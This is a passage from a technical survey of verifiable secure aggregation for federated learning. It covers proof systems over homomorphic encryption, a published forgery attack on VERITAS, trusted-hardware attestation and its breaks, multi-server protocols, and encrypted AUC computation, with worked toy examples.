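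Groth16 and Bulletproofs both rely on elliptic curves, which the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 may affect. Aurora doesn't use elliptic curves, but the server took well over an hour to generate its proofs on the hardest task.

Rinocchio calculates directly with the polynomials that make up ciphertexts, so it doesn't have to imitate their arithmetic. That is why it took only 0.32 seconds on the simplest task. It took 305 seconds on an intermediate task, in which the server multiplied the client's value by a private number, added another and hid both with noise. Most of the extra time therefore comes from proving that the server's own inputs are well formed and that it added the noise correctly. An aggregator that only adds client outputs has nothing of its own to hide and could skip both proofs. Rinocchio can't handle rounding directly, and it gives only about 60 bits of soundness,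 so Viand and colleagues run it three times for each proof.

They concluded that the overhead was already acceptable for high-value applications. Later work has focused on the steps that are hard to prove. Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* uses plonky2, a general proof system, to prove that a server bootstrapped a ciphertext correctly. *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, by Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (CRYPTO 2025), redesigns CKKS to make its computations easier to prove.

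In ordinary CKKS, each rescaling moves the ciphertext to a smaller modulus, so a proof has to handle a different number system after each one. In the redesigned version, the server fills the dropped part with zeros, so the number system stays the same. Cascudo and colleagues prove rescaling as a division with remainder, as in the example with 2289. For relinearization, the server supplies the small pieces and proves that they add up to the right number and are small enough. The simplest range proof looks values up in a table of everything allowed, but that table would need about $2^{300 \times 32768}$ entries, so Cascudo and colleagues first break the polynomials into smaller parts.

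The redesign slows the encrypted calculation only slightly. A CKKS multiplication took 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 7.2 for a fast ordinary implementation, not including the proof. Anyone can check the proofs without a secret key. Cascudo and colleagues leave open whether their method handles bootstrapping efficiently.

### Running the prover under encryption

The server can also produce the proof under encryption. It then only has to prove the calculation on the underlying plaintexts, such as a multiplication, and not relinearization or rounding. *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of protocols that take this approach for BFV and BGV.

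The tests used calculations with $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion, additions and multiplications. One version took the server 21 to 33 times as long as the encrypted calculation alone and produced proofs of 52 to 54 MB. Another took 10 to 14 times as long but produced larger proofs. In both, the client did much less work than if it had done the calculation itself.

In May 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues disclosed a soundness bug in earlier versions and described a concrete attack that exploited it. The bug was in the step that packs the proof into fewer ciphertexts, and it made the proofs appear smaller than they can safely be. Their repair adds a randomized test and more ciphertexts to each proof. The figures above come from measurements they published in October 2026, after the repair.

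A proof produced under encryption has to be decrypted before it can be checked. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* therefore classes such designs as checkable only by the key holder and secure only against passive attackers. Anyone can check a proof about the ciphertexts, and it is also secure against active attackers. Clients that check a result after decryption, as they do in Laminate, would have to hide from the server whether they accepted it.

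Laminate's tests also assume that a client outsources its own calculation. In federated learning, no single client knows all the inputs, so the clients would have to do the check together.

### Hiding known answers among the data

Some designs use much less computation by skipping the proof and mixing the client's data with test values for which the client already knows the answers. The best known is *VERITAS* (2024), a software library for BFV and BGV by Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues. Cheon and Jang report in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* that its overhead ranges from almost none to a few tens of times, depending on the calculation.

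VERITAS offers two ways to hide the test values. In *replication encoding*, the client copies its value into a randomly chosen half of a group of slots and fills the other half with test values. For example, suppose the value is 4, arithmetic is modulo 17 and the server has to triple its input. The client encrypts (5, 4, 4, 2), where 5 and 2 are the test values, and gets back (15, 12, 12, 6). The client checks that the first and last slots hold the expected results, 15 and 6, and that the other two slots agree, then accepts 12.

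To make the client accept 13, the server must change exactly the second and third slots. If it has to guess which two to change, its chance of success is one in six. With 64 slots, the chance is less than one in $10^{18}$.

Cheon and Jang found that the server doesn't have to guess or ever learn the positions. It can work them out under encryption:

1. The server copies the second slot into every position and subtracts it from the original, which gives (1, 0, 0, −2).
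2. It raises every slot to the power 16. Modulo 17, this turns any nonzero number into 1, so the result is (1, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the mask (0, 1, 1, 0), which marks the client's value.
3. It multiplies the honest answer by (1, 0, 0, 1), multiplies the mask by 13 and adds the two. The client decrypts (15, 13, 13, 6) and accepts 13.

If the server had started from the first slot, its mask would have been (1, 0, 0, 0), and changing that slot would have exposed the cheating. The server can filter out bad masks like this one under encryption, because their entries add up to 1, while those of a good mask add up to half the number of slots. It multiplies bad masks by zero and keeps the rest. Testing one more than half of the slots guarantees a good mask. If the server tests fewer and none gives a good mask, it returns the honest answer, and the client sees nothing unusual.

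Cheon and Jang ran the attack on the VERITAS library with 64 slots, on one processor thread:

| Slots tested | Predicted success | Measured success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 51.8% | 8 s |
| 2 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 16 s |
| 4 | 94.3% | 93.4% | 30 s |
| 33 | 100% | 100% | 247 s |

Each measured rate comes from 1,000 attempts, except the last, which comes from one run. The server could test the slots in parallel and finish in under a minute.

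The attack needs a public key that lets the server shift slots by one position. Withholding this key would stop the attack, but no one knows how to bootstrap without it. Cheon and Jang therefore suggest encrypting each slot under a different key, so that the server can't compare the slots.

Even then, the server can guess a property of the client's value. It picks a random 1/32 of all possible values and, under encryption, changes every slot whose value is in that set. The forgery works if the set contains the client's value and none of the test values. With 64 slots, this should happen in 1.13% of attempts, and it happened in 0.8% of the paper's tests. By the paper's formula, the client catches the server in about 64% of attempts, and nothing changes in about 35%.

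The repair might therefore deter a server that fears being caught even once, but not one that loses nothing by being caught. The server's success rate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of slots, so the client would need more than 700,000 slots for each value to reduce it to one in a million.

The other method in VERITAS, *polynomial encoding*, hides a test value at a secret point of a polynomial, and the forgery formula given earlier defeats it with certainty. The server needs the client's help to keep the polynomials short during a long calculation, and the forgery requires extra rounds of this help, so a client that counts the rounds can notice it. But helping takes the client about as much work as calculating in the clear, which removes much of the reason to outsource. Cheon and Jang didn't run this attack, because their software library doesn't support bootstrapping.

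The vADDG scheme, which lets a client evaluate a server's secret function on hidden inputs, had a similar weakness but is easier to repair. It mixed ten test inputs into each batch and was meant to provide 80-bit security. Cheon and Jang's forgery would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, which is 10-bit security. The forgery fails if the client uses 80 test inputs, and with larger batches the total overhead stays at 6 to 10 times, no higher than before.

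None of these schemes has a proof that its integrity follows from the secrecy of the encryption. Such a proof is hard to find because, as the attacks show, the server can calculate with a secret it can't read. Viand and colleagues recommended an earlier design by Chatel's group as one way to build verifiable encryption when the server has no private inputs, but that recommendation no longer looks safe for a server that can multiply freely.

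Both attacks on VERITAS depend on multiplying encrypted values many times. An aggregator can't do this if it has only the public encryption key and the modulus is just large enough for sums. Polynomial encoding is also simple for sums. To encode 4 with the test value 10 at the secret point 3, a client encrypts 4 and 2, because $4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$. The second number acts as a linear tag, like those in the previous section. It has the same weakness, because all clients must know the secret point and any of them can give it to the server.

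### Proofs of aggregation without encryption

Some systems prove the aggregation but let the aggregator see the updates. In *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), each client sends the aggregator its plain update $w_i$, a random number $s_i$, a signature and a commitment $g^{w_i} h^{s_i}$ to each parameter. *zkFL* calls the commitments encryptions, but the aggregator has everything needed to open them. The aggregator adds the updates and produces a zk-SNARK proving that every commitment matches its update, the total is the sum of the updates, and every signature is valid.

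The public statement consists of the clients' commitments and signatures and a commitment to the total. The updates, the random numbers and the total remain in the witness, so outsiders can check the proof without seeing any model.

Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that an aggregator that drops a client's update can't produce a valid proof, but this is true only if the client's commitment stays in the statement being proved. If the aggregator removes the commitment as well, it can produce a valid proof for the sum of the remaining updates. Each client needs the list of commitments to check the proof, so it can confirm its own inclusion by looking for its commitment there. It can't tell whether the aggregator gave other clients a different list.

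A version with a blockchain partly addresses this. The system picks the clients for each round by a verifiable lottery and announces their public keys to the miners, the computers that maintain the blockchain. The miners check the proof and record a hash of the total's commitment, and everyone sees the same record. But each client only checks that the hash is there, so it relies on the miners to notice if its own commitment is missing.

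The overhead is very high for a sum. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, generating the proof took about 55 minutes, and checking it took about half as long. By comparison, adding 32 encrypted updates took 1.4 seconds in tests by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues. Each zkFL client also spent 10 to 20 minutes computing commitments for a model half the size of ResNet50. Wang, Dong and colleagues estimate that protection triples the data sent, to about 1.5 GB per client for ResNet50.

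If miners do the check, the clients don't have to, but they must wait until the blockchain record is final. This takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin, so 100 rounds on Bitcoin would involve about four days of waiting.

Most of this work seems unnecessary if only clients check the result. If the aggregator revealed the sum of the random numbers, clients could check the total as they do in LightVeriFL. The zk-SNARK is useful mainly for miners and other outsiders who mustn't see the total.

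*zkFDL* (Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi, 2023; later renamed zkDFL) also combines zero-knowledge proofs with a blockchain, aiming to add privacy to decentralized federated learning and reduce the blockchain's computation. Here too, clients can confirm their inclusion only if the proof refers to a public list of inputs in which they can find their own.

Neither design replaces homomorphic encryption. Wang, Dong and colleagues leave an aggregator that reconstructs training data from the updates to future work.

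### When is a proof worth more than a hash?

*Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* proposes that outsourcing makes sense only if the client can encrypt, verify and decrypt in less time than the plain calculation would take. Averaging almost never meets this condition, because the plain calculation is a few additions per parameter. Clients outsource averaging to keep their inputs secret from each other, so they need a check that adds little to each round, such as signed hashes or commitments.

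A proof is worth considering for a sum if an outsider, such as a regulator, must be able to check that the server added correctly without learning the total or trusting any client. It may also suit clients that want to check the ciphertext before decrypting it and can't use hashes of masked values.

The case for a proof is much stronger when the server multiplies hidden values. In the hybrid scheme with the PASTA cipher, for example, clients can't easily repeat the conversion that took the server 1,451 seconds per client. If the overhead of Groth16 or Rinocchio in the hardest test carried over, proving that conversion would take more than a year. At Laminate's overhead of 10 to 33 times, it would take 4 to 13 hours. That is still too slow for every round of training, but a consortium could wait until the server has committed to its results, then choose a few rounds at random and demand proofs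 for those.

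## Can secure hardware or several servers replace a proof?

Clients can accept a total without a mathematical proof if they have another good reason to think the server ran the right program. A processor can sign a statement identifying the program it is running, or several servers can share the work so that no single one can falsify the result. Both approaches can take seconds where proofs take minutes or hours, but clients have to trust the processor's maker or the independence of the server operators.

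### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a program in memory that the machine's administrator and operating system can't read or change, at least in principle. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine.

Clients can't see into the server, so they rely on remote attestation, which Rizzini and colleagues describe in these steps:

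1. When the program loads, the processor hashes its code, configuration and initial state. This hash is the measurement $m$.
2. The client sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
3. The program supplies some data $u$ of its own, such as a public key or the hash of a result.
4. The processor computes the quote $q = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, u)$ with a secret key $sk$ that its maker has certified. (The bars mean that the three values are joined together.)
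5. The client checks the signature, compares $m$ with the measurement it expects, and confirms that the nonce is its own.

Without the signature, any computer could pose as a TEE. Without the nonce, the operator could run the honest program once and reuse its quote after switching to another program. If $u$ didn't include the result, the operator could run the honest program inside the TEE but send clients a total computed elsewhere.

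A matching measurement shows only that the expected program was loaded. Someone still has to read the source code to check that the program adds updates correctly, as Rizzini and colleagues point out. Clients also depend on the hardware maker's certificates, which change over time, so an auditor may struggle to check a quote years later. The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 may affect the elliptic-curve keys that Intel and AMD use to sign quotes.

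In the simplest design, clients send their updates to an enclave over an encrypted channel, and the enclave decrypts and adds them. Rizzini and colleagues report that Kalapaaking and colleagues took 2.7 seconds to aggregate an image classifier from 40 clients this way. zkFL's proof, for a different classifier, took nearly an hour. But anyone who can read the enclave's memory can see every client's update, so this design loses the protection that homomorphic encryption offers.

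### V-FLEX: encryption for secrecy, an enclave for the check

V-FLEX, which Bouamama, Benkaouz and Ouzzif published in 2025, keeps the updates encrypted even inside the server's enclave. The clients generate a CKKS threshold key together, and the clients' and server's enclaves attest to each other before training. By Rizzini and colleagues' account, each round then goes as follows:

1. Each client encrypts its update. An enclave on the client's machine computes a homomorphic hash of the ciphertext, and the client sends both to the server.
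2. The server's enclave checks each ciphertext against its hash.
3. The server adds the ciphertexts outside the enclave, while the enclave adds the hashes.
4. The enclave obtains a quote that includes the total hash.
5. The clients check the quote, hash the encrypted total themselves and compare. If the hashes match, they decrypt together.

Suppose the hash of $(b, a)$ is $3b + 7a \bmod 1000$. The threshold ciphertexts from earlier, (77, 418), (363, 584) and (194, 833), then have the hashes 157, 177 and 413, which add up to 747. The correct encrypted total, (634, 835), also has the hash 747. If the server adds 120 to the first number of the total to raise the decrypted sum by 3, the hash becomes 107 and the clients refuse to decrypt. The server learns nothing about the key from this refusal.

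This toy hash is easy to cheat, because adding 7 to $b$ and subtracting 3 from $a$ leaves it unchanged. V-FLEX uses a hash based on SWIFFT, a lattice construction. Nobody knows how to find such changes for SWIFFT as long as the entries stay small.

Rizzini and colleagues report the overhead for ten clients training a small classifier of handwritten digits. The server took about 80 milliseconds per round to produce evidence for the sum, and a client needed 10 milliseconds to check it. Each client downloaded an extra 168 KB. The client's own hashing and attestation took another 10 milliseconds and added 63 KB.

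Clients could add the hashes without the enclave if each client signed its own hash, as in PriVeriFL, and for ten hospitals the extra signatures would hardly matter. It is also odd that the enclave checks hashes instead of adding the ciphertexts itself, since hashing a whole ciphertext to check it takes at least as much work as adding it to a running total.

The enclave also does not control who takes part. The server decides which ciphertexts reach it, so it can hold back the second client's ciphertext, report a dropout and get a valid quote for the remaining two. Rizzini and colleagues say V-FLEX detects omissions, but it can detect only the omission of ciphertexts the enclave has already received, unless clients also compare participant lists.

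### What happens when the hardware leaks

Attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels, such as a program's timing or memory use pattern. In V-FLEX, an attacker who reads the server's enclave sees only ciphertexts and hashes. Leaking the attestation key would be more serious, because anyone who has it could sign a quote for any program and any total, which would break integrity as well as confidentiality.

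Moving the attestation key to a separate security chip, as AMD does, helps only partly. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) points out that such systems often use the protected key to certify a second key, for example for an encrypted connection, which is kept in the TEE's ordinary memory. An attacker who steals the second key can send false data over a connection that the other parties believe is attested.

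Physical attacks on secure hardware have become cheap. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and costs under $1,000 to build. They used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then forge quotes. Shortly before, a team including KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had published Battering RAM, a $50 device that redirects memory addresses, letting an attacker alter or replay the encrypted memory of SGX and SEV-SNP programs. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against such attacks.

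An aggregator that owns its server has the physical access these attacks require. If it rents the machine, it needs the cloud company's help to get that access. Hardware protection is therefore most convincing when a separate company runs the data centre and wouldn't collude with the aggregator.

### Exclaves: integrity without secrets

ExclaveFL, called VerifiableFL in earlier versions, is designed for hardware that leaks the data inside it. Guo and colleagues define an *exclave* as an environment whose operator may read everything in it but can't change the computation. Only the hardware uses the signing key, so no software can leak it.

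Ordinary attestation describes a program when it starts. ExclaveFL instead produces a signed record for each step of training, containing hashes of the step's inputs, code and output. If an exclave multiplies the Paillier ciphertexts 88, 1097 and 709, its record contains the hashes of these three numbers, of the program and of the result, 824. Each client's record contains the hash of the ciphertext it produced. An auditor links the records wherever an output hash matches an input hash, which gives a graph of the entire training run. If the aggregator left out 1097, the second client's output hash would match no input hash. If it used the old ciphertext 22, the matching client record would be from the wrong round.

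Guo and colleagues built their prototype on NVIDIA's FLARE without changing the framework. The prototype cut training throughput by less than 12%. For the language model GPT-2 with four clients, Rizzini and colleagues list about 5 seconds per round for evidence that the aggregation was correct and 1.5 seconds for evidence about which updates the aggregator admitted.

Exclaves don't keep data secret, so the operator of an aggregation exclave could read any unencrypted updates sent to it. Homomorphic encryption would suit exclaves well, because a server needs no secrets to add ciphertexts. Guo and colleagues didn't test this combination.

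True exclaves don't exist yet because they require small changes to manufacturers' proprietary firmware. The prototype uses existing AMD machines with a virtual security module and gives slightly weaker guarantees. The design withstands attacks that read memory but not attacks that alter it, so a device like Battering RAM would also threaten its integrity.

Both enclaves and exclaves have trouble keeping state from one round to the next. A restarted enclave has to reload its state from a disk that the operator controls, and the operator can supply an old copy. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is also validly encrypted. The operator could then run a round twice, once without the second client, and subtract the totals to get that client's contribution. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) addresses this problem for a training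 method that adds privacy noise and has to keep state between rounds. In its design, clients audit the enclave-based server.

### Two servers with half the data each

Zhou's scheme uses linear tags and relies on a second server instead of special hardware. Clients check the tags against the total. A *computation server* and a *verification server* each hold one part of every update, and neither part alone reveals anything. The scheme needs no homomorphic encryption.

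The verification server shares a different secret key with each client. Both sides use it to generate the same random pad for the round, so nobody has to send the pad. The client subtracts the pad from its value and sends the rest to the computation server. With the three scores and arithmetic modulo 101:

| Client | Score | Pad, known to the verification server | Sent to the computation server |
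|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 93 |
| 3 | 9 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The two totals add up to 20. To keep the servers from learning this sum, the verification server subtracts another pad, say 33, which all clients know, and sends $14 - 33 = 82$ modulo 101 to the computation server. The computation server adds its own total, 6, and sends 88 to the clients. They add 33 and get 121, which is 20 modulo 101.

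The clients split their tags between the servers too, so neither server can use a client's tag to test guesses about its data. With 20,000 parameters, a client needed 18 milliseconds to prepare its upload and 9.5 milliseconds to check the total. Zhou reports that these steps are about 7 and 2.4 times as fast, respectively, as in OPSA, an earlier scheme that relies on a TEE.

Zhou also protects the starting model, in which a single server could otherwise hide a backdoor. Each server sends the clients a random seed, and the clients generate the initial parameters from both seeds. For a pretrained model, the clients download the weights from a public source they trust.

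The scheme assumes that the servers don't collude and that the clients follow the protocol. Zhou excludes the case where a client colludes with one server, which can help that server forge a total. In the basic protocol, the verification server relies solely on the computation server for the list of clients that took part, so the computation server could leave out a client and call it a dropout. Clients could prevent this by telling both servers that they took part.

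### Three servers, and clients that can leave

Clients in Zhou's scheme have to return to collect the total. In SealAgg, by Gao and colleagues, clients can disconnect as soon as they upload their updates, which suits phones. Three servers with different roles aggregate the updates and do all the checking.

Each client puts the evidence inside its update before encrypting it. Part of the evidence is two hidden linear projections, which are weighted sums of the update's entries. For example, if the secret weights for one projection are 17 and 5 modulo 101, a client with (1, 2) adds the entry $17 \times 1 + 5 \times 2 = 27$, and a client with (2, 1) adds 39. The servers sum the extended vectors to get (3, 3, 66), which passes the check because $17 \times 3 + 5 \times 3 = 66$. If a server changed the first two entries to (4, 3), the third would have to be 83 to pass.

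The client also includes a "heartbeat", a value tied to the context of the round, which should expose a ciphertext from the wrong round. The servers aggregate these values along with the update, so they don't need a separate verification system. Gao and colleagues report that the check adds little to the total running time.

The analysis covers a malicious server, but the clients never see the evidence and rely on the servers that do the check to report the outcome honestly.

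### Servers that hold the decryption key

Several servers can also share the key of a threshold encryption scheme, so that clients don't have to help decrypt. But a malicious server could present one client's ciphertext as the total and have the other servers decrypt it.

In *Mario*, a 2024 protocol by Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, the decrypting servers check that a ciphertext is the sum of the clients' ciphertexts. A server that has all the ciphertexts can do this by adding them again, which is quick with a lattice scheme.

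In Mario, the servers generate a lattice-based key together, and any $t$ of the $n$ servers can decrypt. With five servers and $t = 3$, two malicious servers can neither read an update nor stop the others from computing the total. The clients accept the result that a majority of servers agree on, so they can still get the correct total when a minority cheats, not just detect the cheating. If $t = 5$, even four malicious servers can't read an update, but any one server can block decryption.

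Honest servers can also notice when a malicious server sends clients a tampered model. With only one server, clients have no second copy to compare. Mario also has each client prove that its input lies in the allowed range.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Mario ran 3.4 times as fast as Elsa, an earlier two-server protocol, and 283 times as fast as Prio+, another multi-server protocol. It was 3 to 9 times as fast as ACORN, which uses one server and also checks inputs. However, each client's upload is still about as large as the model, and the servers' total traffic grows in proportion to the number of servers.

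Mario assumes that the same servers stay malicious throughout, that at least two clients are honest, and that the servers have a broadcast channel on which nobody can send different messages to different servers. New servers can join during training, and the servers can replace all their key shares, which makes previously stolen shares useless.

The VTSAFL protocol, by Wang, Han and Meng, lets clients check each server's part of the decryption instead of relying on a majority. It uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals only one function of the encrypted data, in this case the combined model. Each server holds a share of this key and sends clients a partial decryption with a short proof that it used the correct share.

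The proof shows that two numbers have the same secret exponent. Suppose an aggregator's key share is 4, arithmetic is modulo 23, and the setup published $2^4 = 16$. In the current round, the aggregator has to raise 3 to its key share, which gives $3^4 = 12$. It proves that it did so as follows:

1. It picks a random number, say 5, and sends $2^5 = 9$ and $3^5 = 13$.
2. The client sends a random challenge, say 3.
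3. The aggregator replies with $5 + 3 \times 4 = 17$, which is 6 modulo 11. (Exponents repeat after 11 steps here.)
4. The client checks that $2^6 = 9 \times 16^3$ and $3^6 = 13 \times 12^3$. Both sides of the first equation are 18, and both sides of the second are 16.

If the aggregator had returned 13 instead of 12, the right side of the second equation would be $13 \times 13^3 = 18$, and the client would discard its contribution. Any $t$ valid contributions are enough to finish the decryption. The proof doesn't show that 3 was the right starting number, so the clients must establish that separately.

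Up to $t-1$ colluding aggregators can't read the combined model. In tests on handwritten digits, VTSAFL was as accurate as existing schemes but took over 40% less total training time and up to 50% less communication. The size of a partial decryption doesn't depend on the number of clients, which helps large groups. However, functional encryption usually needs a trusted authority to create the keys, and an authority that kept the master key could undo the protection from splitting the other keys.

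### Filtering updates that no server can read

Adding encrypted values is easy, but an aggregator may also need to discard suspicious updates, for example by sorting the clients' values and dropping the extremes. Sorting under encryption is slow. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a random factor $r$ that no server knows.

The clients encrypt their updates under a key that two or more servers control jointly, multiply them by the encrypted $r$, and distribute the pieces among the servers. The servers compute the statistics the filter needs, decrypt the results together and sort the decrypted values. If three clients' updates have the sizes 4, 7 and 90 and $r = 13$, the servers get 52, 91 and 1170. They can identify the third update as an outlier without learning its actual size.

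However, the servers learn more than the order. If all clients have the same factor, as a comparison requires, the servers also see that the third value is about 13 times the second. A client that colludes with a server could reveal that its own value is 4, and the server could then compute $r = 52/4 = 13$ and the other two sizes. These sizes are only summaries of the updates, but leaking them seems a real drawback of sorting in the clear.

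Kasyap and colleagues' system verifies the filtering as well as the sum. It needs only one honest server for both secrecy and correctness. It supports several published filtering rules and ran up to 100 times as fast as Prio and 10 times as fast as ELSA. Proving a filter correct over ciphertexts would require the computationally demanding range proofs described in the previous section, so using several servers has a clearer advantage for filtering than for a plain sum.

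### Who would run the servers?

The designs differ in how many servers have to collude before protection fails.

| Design | Servers | Who must collude to read an update | Who must collude to falsify the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | 2 | Both servers | One server and one client, or both servers |
| VTSAFL | $s$, of which $t$ decrypt | $t$ aggregators can read the combined model, but not a single client's update | The proofs expose false partial decryptions even if all collude |
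| Mario | $n$, of which $t$ decrypt | $t$ servers | At least half of the servers |
| PRoVEFL | 2 or more | All servers | All servers |

If enough servers collude, the clients get no warning. In Zhou's scheme, the verification server would only have to send its pads to the computation server, which could then add 60 to 45 to get the first client's score. The servers could do the same for every earlier round whose data they had kept.

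If a consortium of hospitals runs the servers itself, Zhou's scheme is considerably weaker, because the hospital with the computation server is also a client and knows the secret weights of the tags. That hospital could change the total and adjust the tag to match. Mario and PRoVEFL suit this arrangement better, since their guarantees don't depend on keeping such a secret from the servers.

Outside operators have done this work before, at least for counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phones in the United States used a version of Prio to split statistics from Apple and Google's exposure notification system between two servers. The Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, ran one server, and the National Cancer Institute ran the other. Both had reputations to protect and little to gain from the data. Independent operators are harder to find for a commercial model, because whoever pays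 for the servers probably also chooses who runs them.

Separate companies can run the two servers and still not be independent. If both operators rent machines from the same cloud company, that company may be able to read both halves. If they run the same software, an intruder who finds one flaw can enter both servers. If they are in the same country, one court order might cover both.

### Trusting a chip maker instead

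Clients who use secure hardware trust its maker, which has no stake in their model and would risk its business by certifying a false key. They also don't have to find and pay a second operator. But a single flaw in the maker's chips affects everyone who uses them. Until the maker revokes a stolen key, an attacker can use it to forge quotes for any project that accepts quotes from that machine.

Server operators can collude simply by agreeing to share files, while extracting a chip's key takes equipment and skill. However, clients can choose and replace their server operators, and add a third if they doubt the first two, while few can replace Intel or AMD as their chip maker.

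Neither secure hardware nor several servers can give an outsider the same assurance as a mathematical proof. A regulator who checks an attestation quote must trust the chip maker, and one who relies on Mario must trust that most of its servers were honest. For a small consortium that needs only a sum, signed hashes detect a false total with one ordinary server. Extra servers or hardware make more sense if clients can't stay online, if training must continue when a server cheats, or if the server has to filter updates.

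Secure hardware and multiple servers can also be combined. In the system by Kalapaaking and colleagues, several nodes each aggregate the updates in their own SGX enclave and then agree on the result. An attacker would have to break or corrupt several machines to get a false model accepted. But the machines all use Intel chips, so a method that breaks one would probably break the rest. Using enclaves from different makers would remove that weakness, and processing only ciphertexts inside them would keep the updates secret even if every chip leaked.

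## How are encrypted scores and predictions combined?

When hospitals test a finished model, they exchange counts and scores in short vectors that take almost no time to encrypt. But these values are easy to guess from a hash, and they often have to be combined into something other than a sum, such as a ratio, a ranking or the class with the highest score. Either the aggregator has to multiply or compare encrypted values, or the clients have to finish the calculation themselves and see more than the final answer.

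### From scores to AUC

A diagnostic model usually gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and a doctor considers everyone above a threshold probably ill. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients (true positives) but also flags more healthy ones (false positives). The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged, for every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

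Hospitals can't average their AUCs to get the joint AUC. Suppose hospital 1 has sick patients with scores 0.6 and 0.4 and healthy ones with 0.3 and 0.1. Hospital 2 has sick patients with 0.9 and 0.8 and healthy ones with 0.7 and 0.55. Each hospital's AUC is 1. But when hospital 2's healthy patients are compared with hospital 1's sick ones, the healthy patient scores higher in three of the four pairs. Only 13 of all 16 sick-healthy pairs are therefore in the right order, and the joint AUC is 0.81.

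Counts do add up. Each hospital counts its true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) at a few agreed thresholds:

| Threshold | Hospital 1: TP, FP | Hospital 2: TP, FP | Total: TP, FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| 0.25 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |
| 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

The AUC follows from the totals by adding up strips under the curve, starting from zero counts:

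$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_i (TP_i + TP_{i-1})(FP_i - FP_{i-1})}{2PN}$$

$P$ and $N$ are the total numbers of sick and healthy patients. Here the numerator is $2 \cdot 0 + 5 \cdot 2 + 7 \cdot 1 + 8 \cdot 1 = 25$ and the denominator is $2 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 = 32$, which gives 0.78. The exact value is 0.81. The estimate differs because four thresholds can't separate a sick patient with a score of 0.4 from a healthy one with a score of 0.3. More thresholds reduce the error.

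If everyone may see the totals, the aggregator only has to add. In *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025), clients sort their scores into bins, separately for positive and negative cases, and combine the histograms with secure aggregation. The server then estimates the whole curve from the combined histograms. With about 100 points per distribution, the area between the estimated and true ROC curves was often close to 0.001. The paper assumes that the server follows the protocol, but since the server only computes a sum, clients could check it with the signed commitments described earlier.

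As with survival curves, though, two hospitals that see the totals can work out each other's counts. Xu and Cormode also cite earlier work showing that even a finished ROC curve may leak sensitive information. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), each client proves in zero knowledge that its model's error is below a threshold, without sharing the numbers. That suits a yes-or-no decision about a model but doesn't produce a joint AUC.

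### FHAUC: one ratio from encrypted counts

FHAUC hides the totals from the aggregator and lets the clients learn only the AUC. The clients share one CKKS key. Each client computes the sums $TP_i + TP_{i-1}$ and differences $FP_i - FP_{i-1}$ before encrypting, because these need only its own counts. Hospital 1 encrypts the sums (0, 1, 3, 4) and the differences (0, 0, 1, 1), and hospital 2 encrypts (2, 4, 4, 4) and (0, 2, 0, 0). Both also encrypt their numbers of sick and healthy patients.

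The aggregator adds the ciphertexts to get encryptions of (2, 5, 7, 8) and (0, 2, 1, 1), multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and adds the products to get an encryption of 25. It also multiplies the encrypted totals, 4 and 4, to get an encryption of 16. CKKS has no division operation, so the clients have to decrypt both numbers, divide 25 by 16 and halve the result.

But the denominator can give a hospital away. Suppose hospital 1 has 8 sick and 5 healthy patients and decrypts a denominator of 77. The totals must be 11 sick and 7 healthy, so hospital 2 has 3 sick and 2 healthy patients. To prevent this, the aggregator picks random numbers $c$ and $d$ and returns encryptions of

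$$d \cdot \mathrm{num} + c \cdot \mathrm{denom} \quad \text{and} \quad d \cdot \mathrm{denom}$$

together with the ratio $c/d$. With $c = 3$ and $d = 2$, the clients decrypt 98 and 32 and compute $98/32 - 1.5 = 1.5625$, which halves to 0.78. They never see 25 or 16.

In this version, an aggregator that adds 5 to the encrypted numerator raises the AUC from 0.78 to 0.94, and no client can tell.

### Catching a malicious aggregator with a second run

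The protected variant of FHAUC runs the whole calculation twice on the same counts, each time with different random values that the clients share and the aggregator doesn't know. Together, these values make the same forgery produce a different AUC in each run, so the clients reject both AUCs if they differ.

| What the clients do | What it stops the aggregator from doing |
|---|---|
| Multiply the entries by secret factors | Adding to the result or scaling it |
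| Add random values that cancel across all clients | Leaving out or replacing one client |
| Split entries into pieces and shuffle them | Changing the counts at a chosen threshold |

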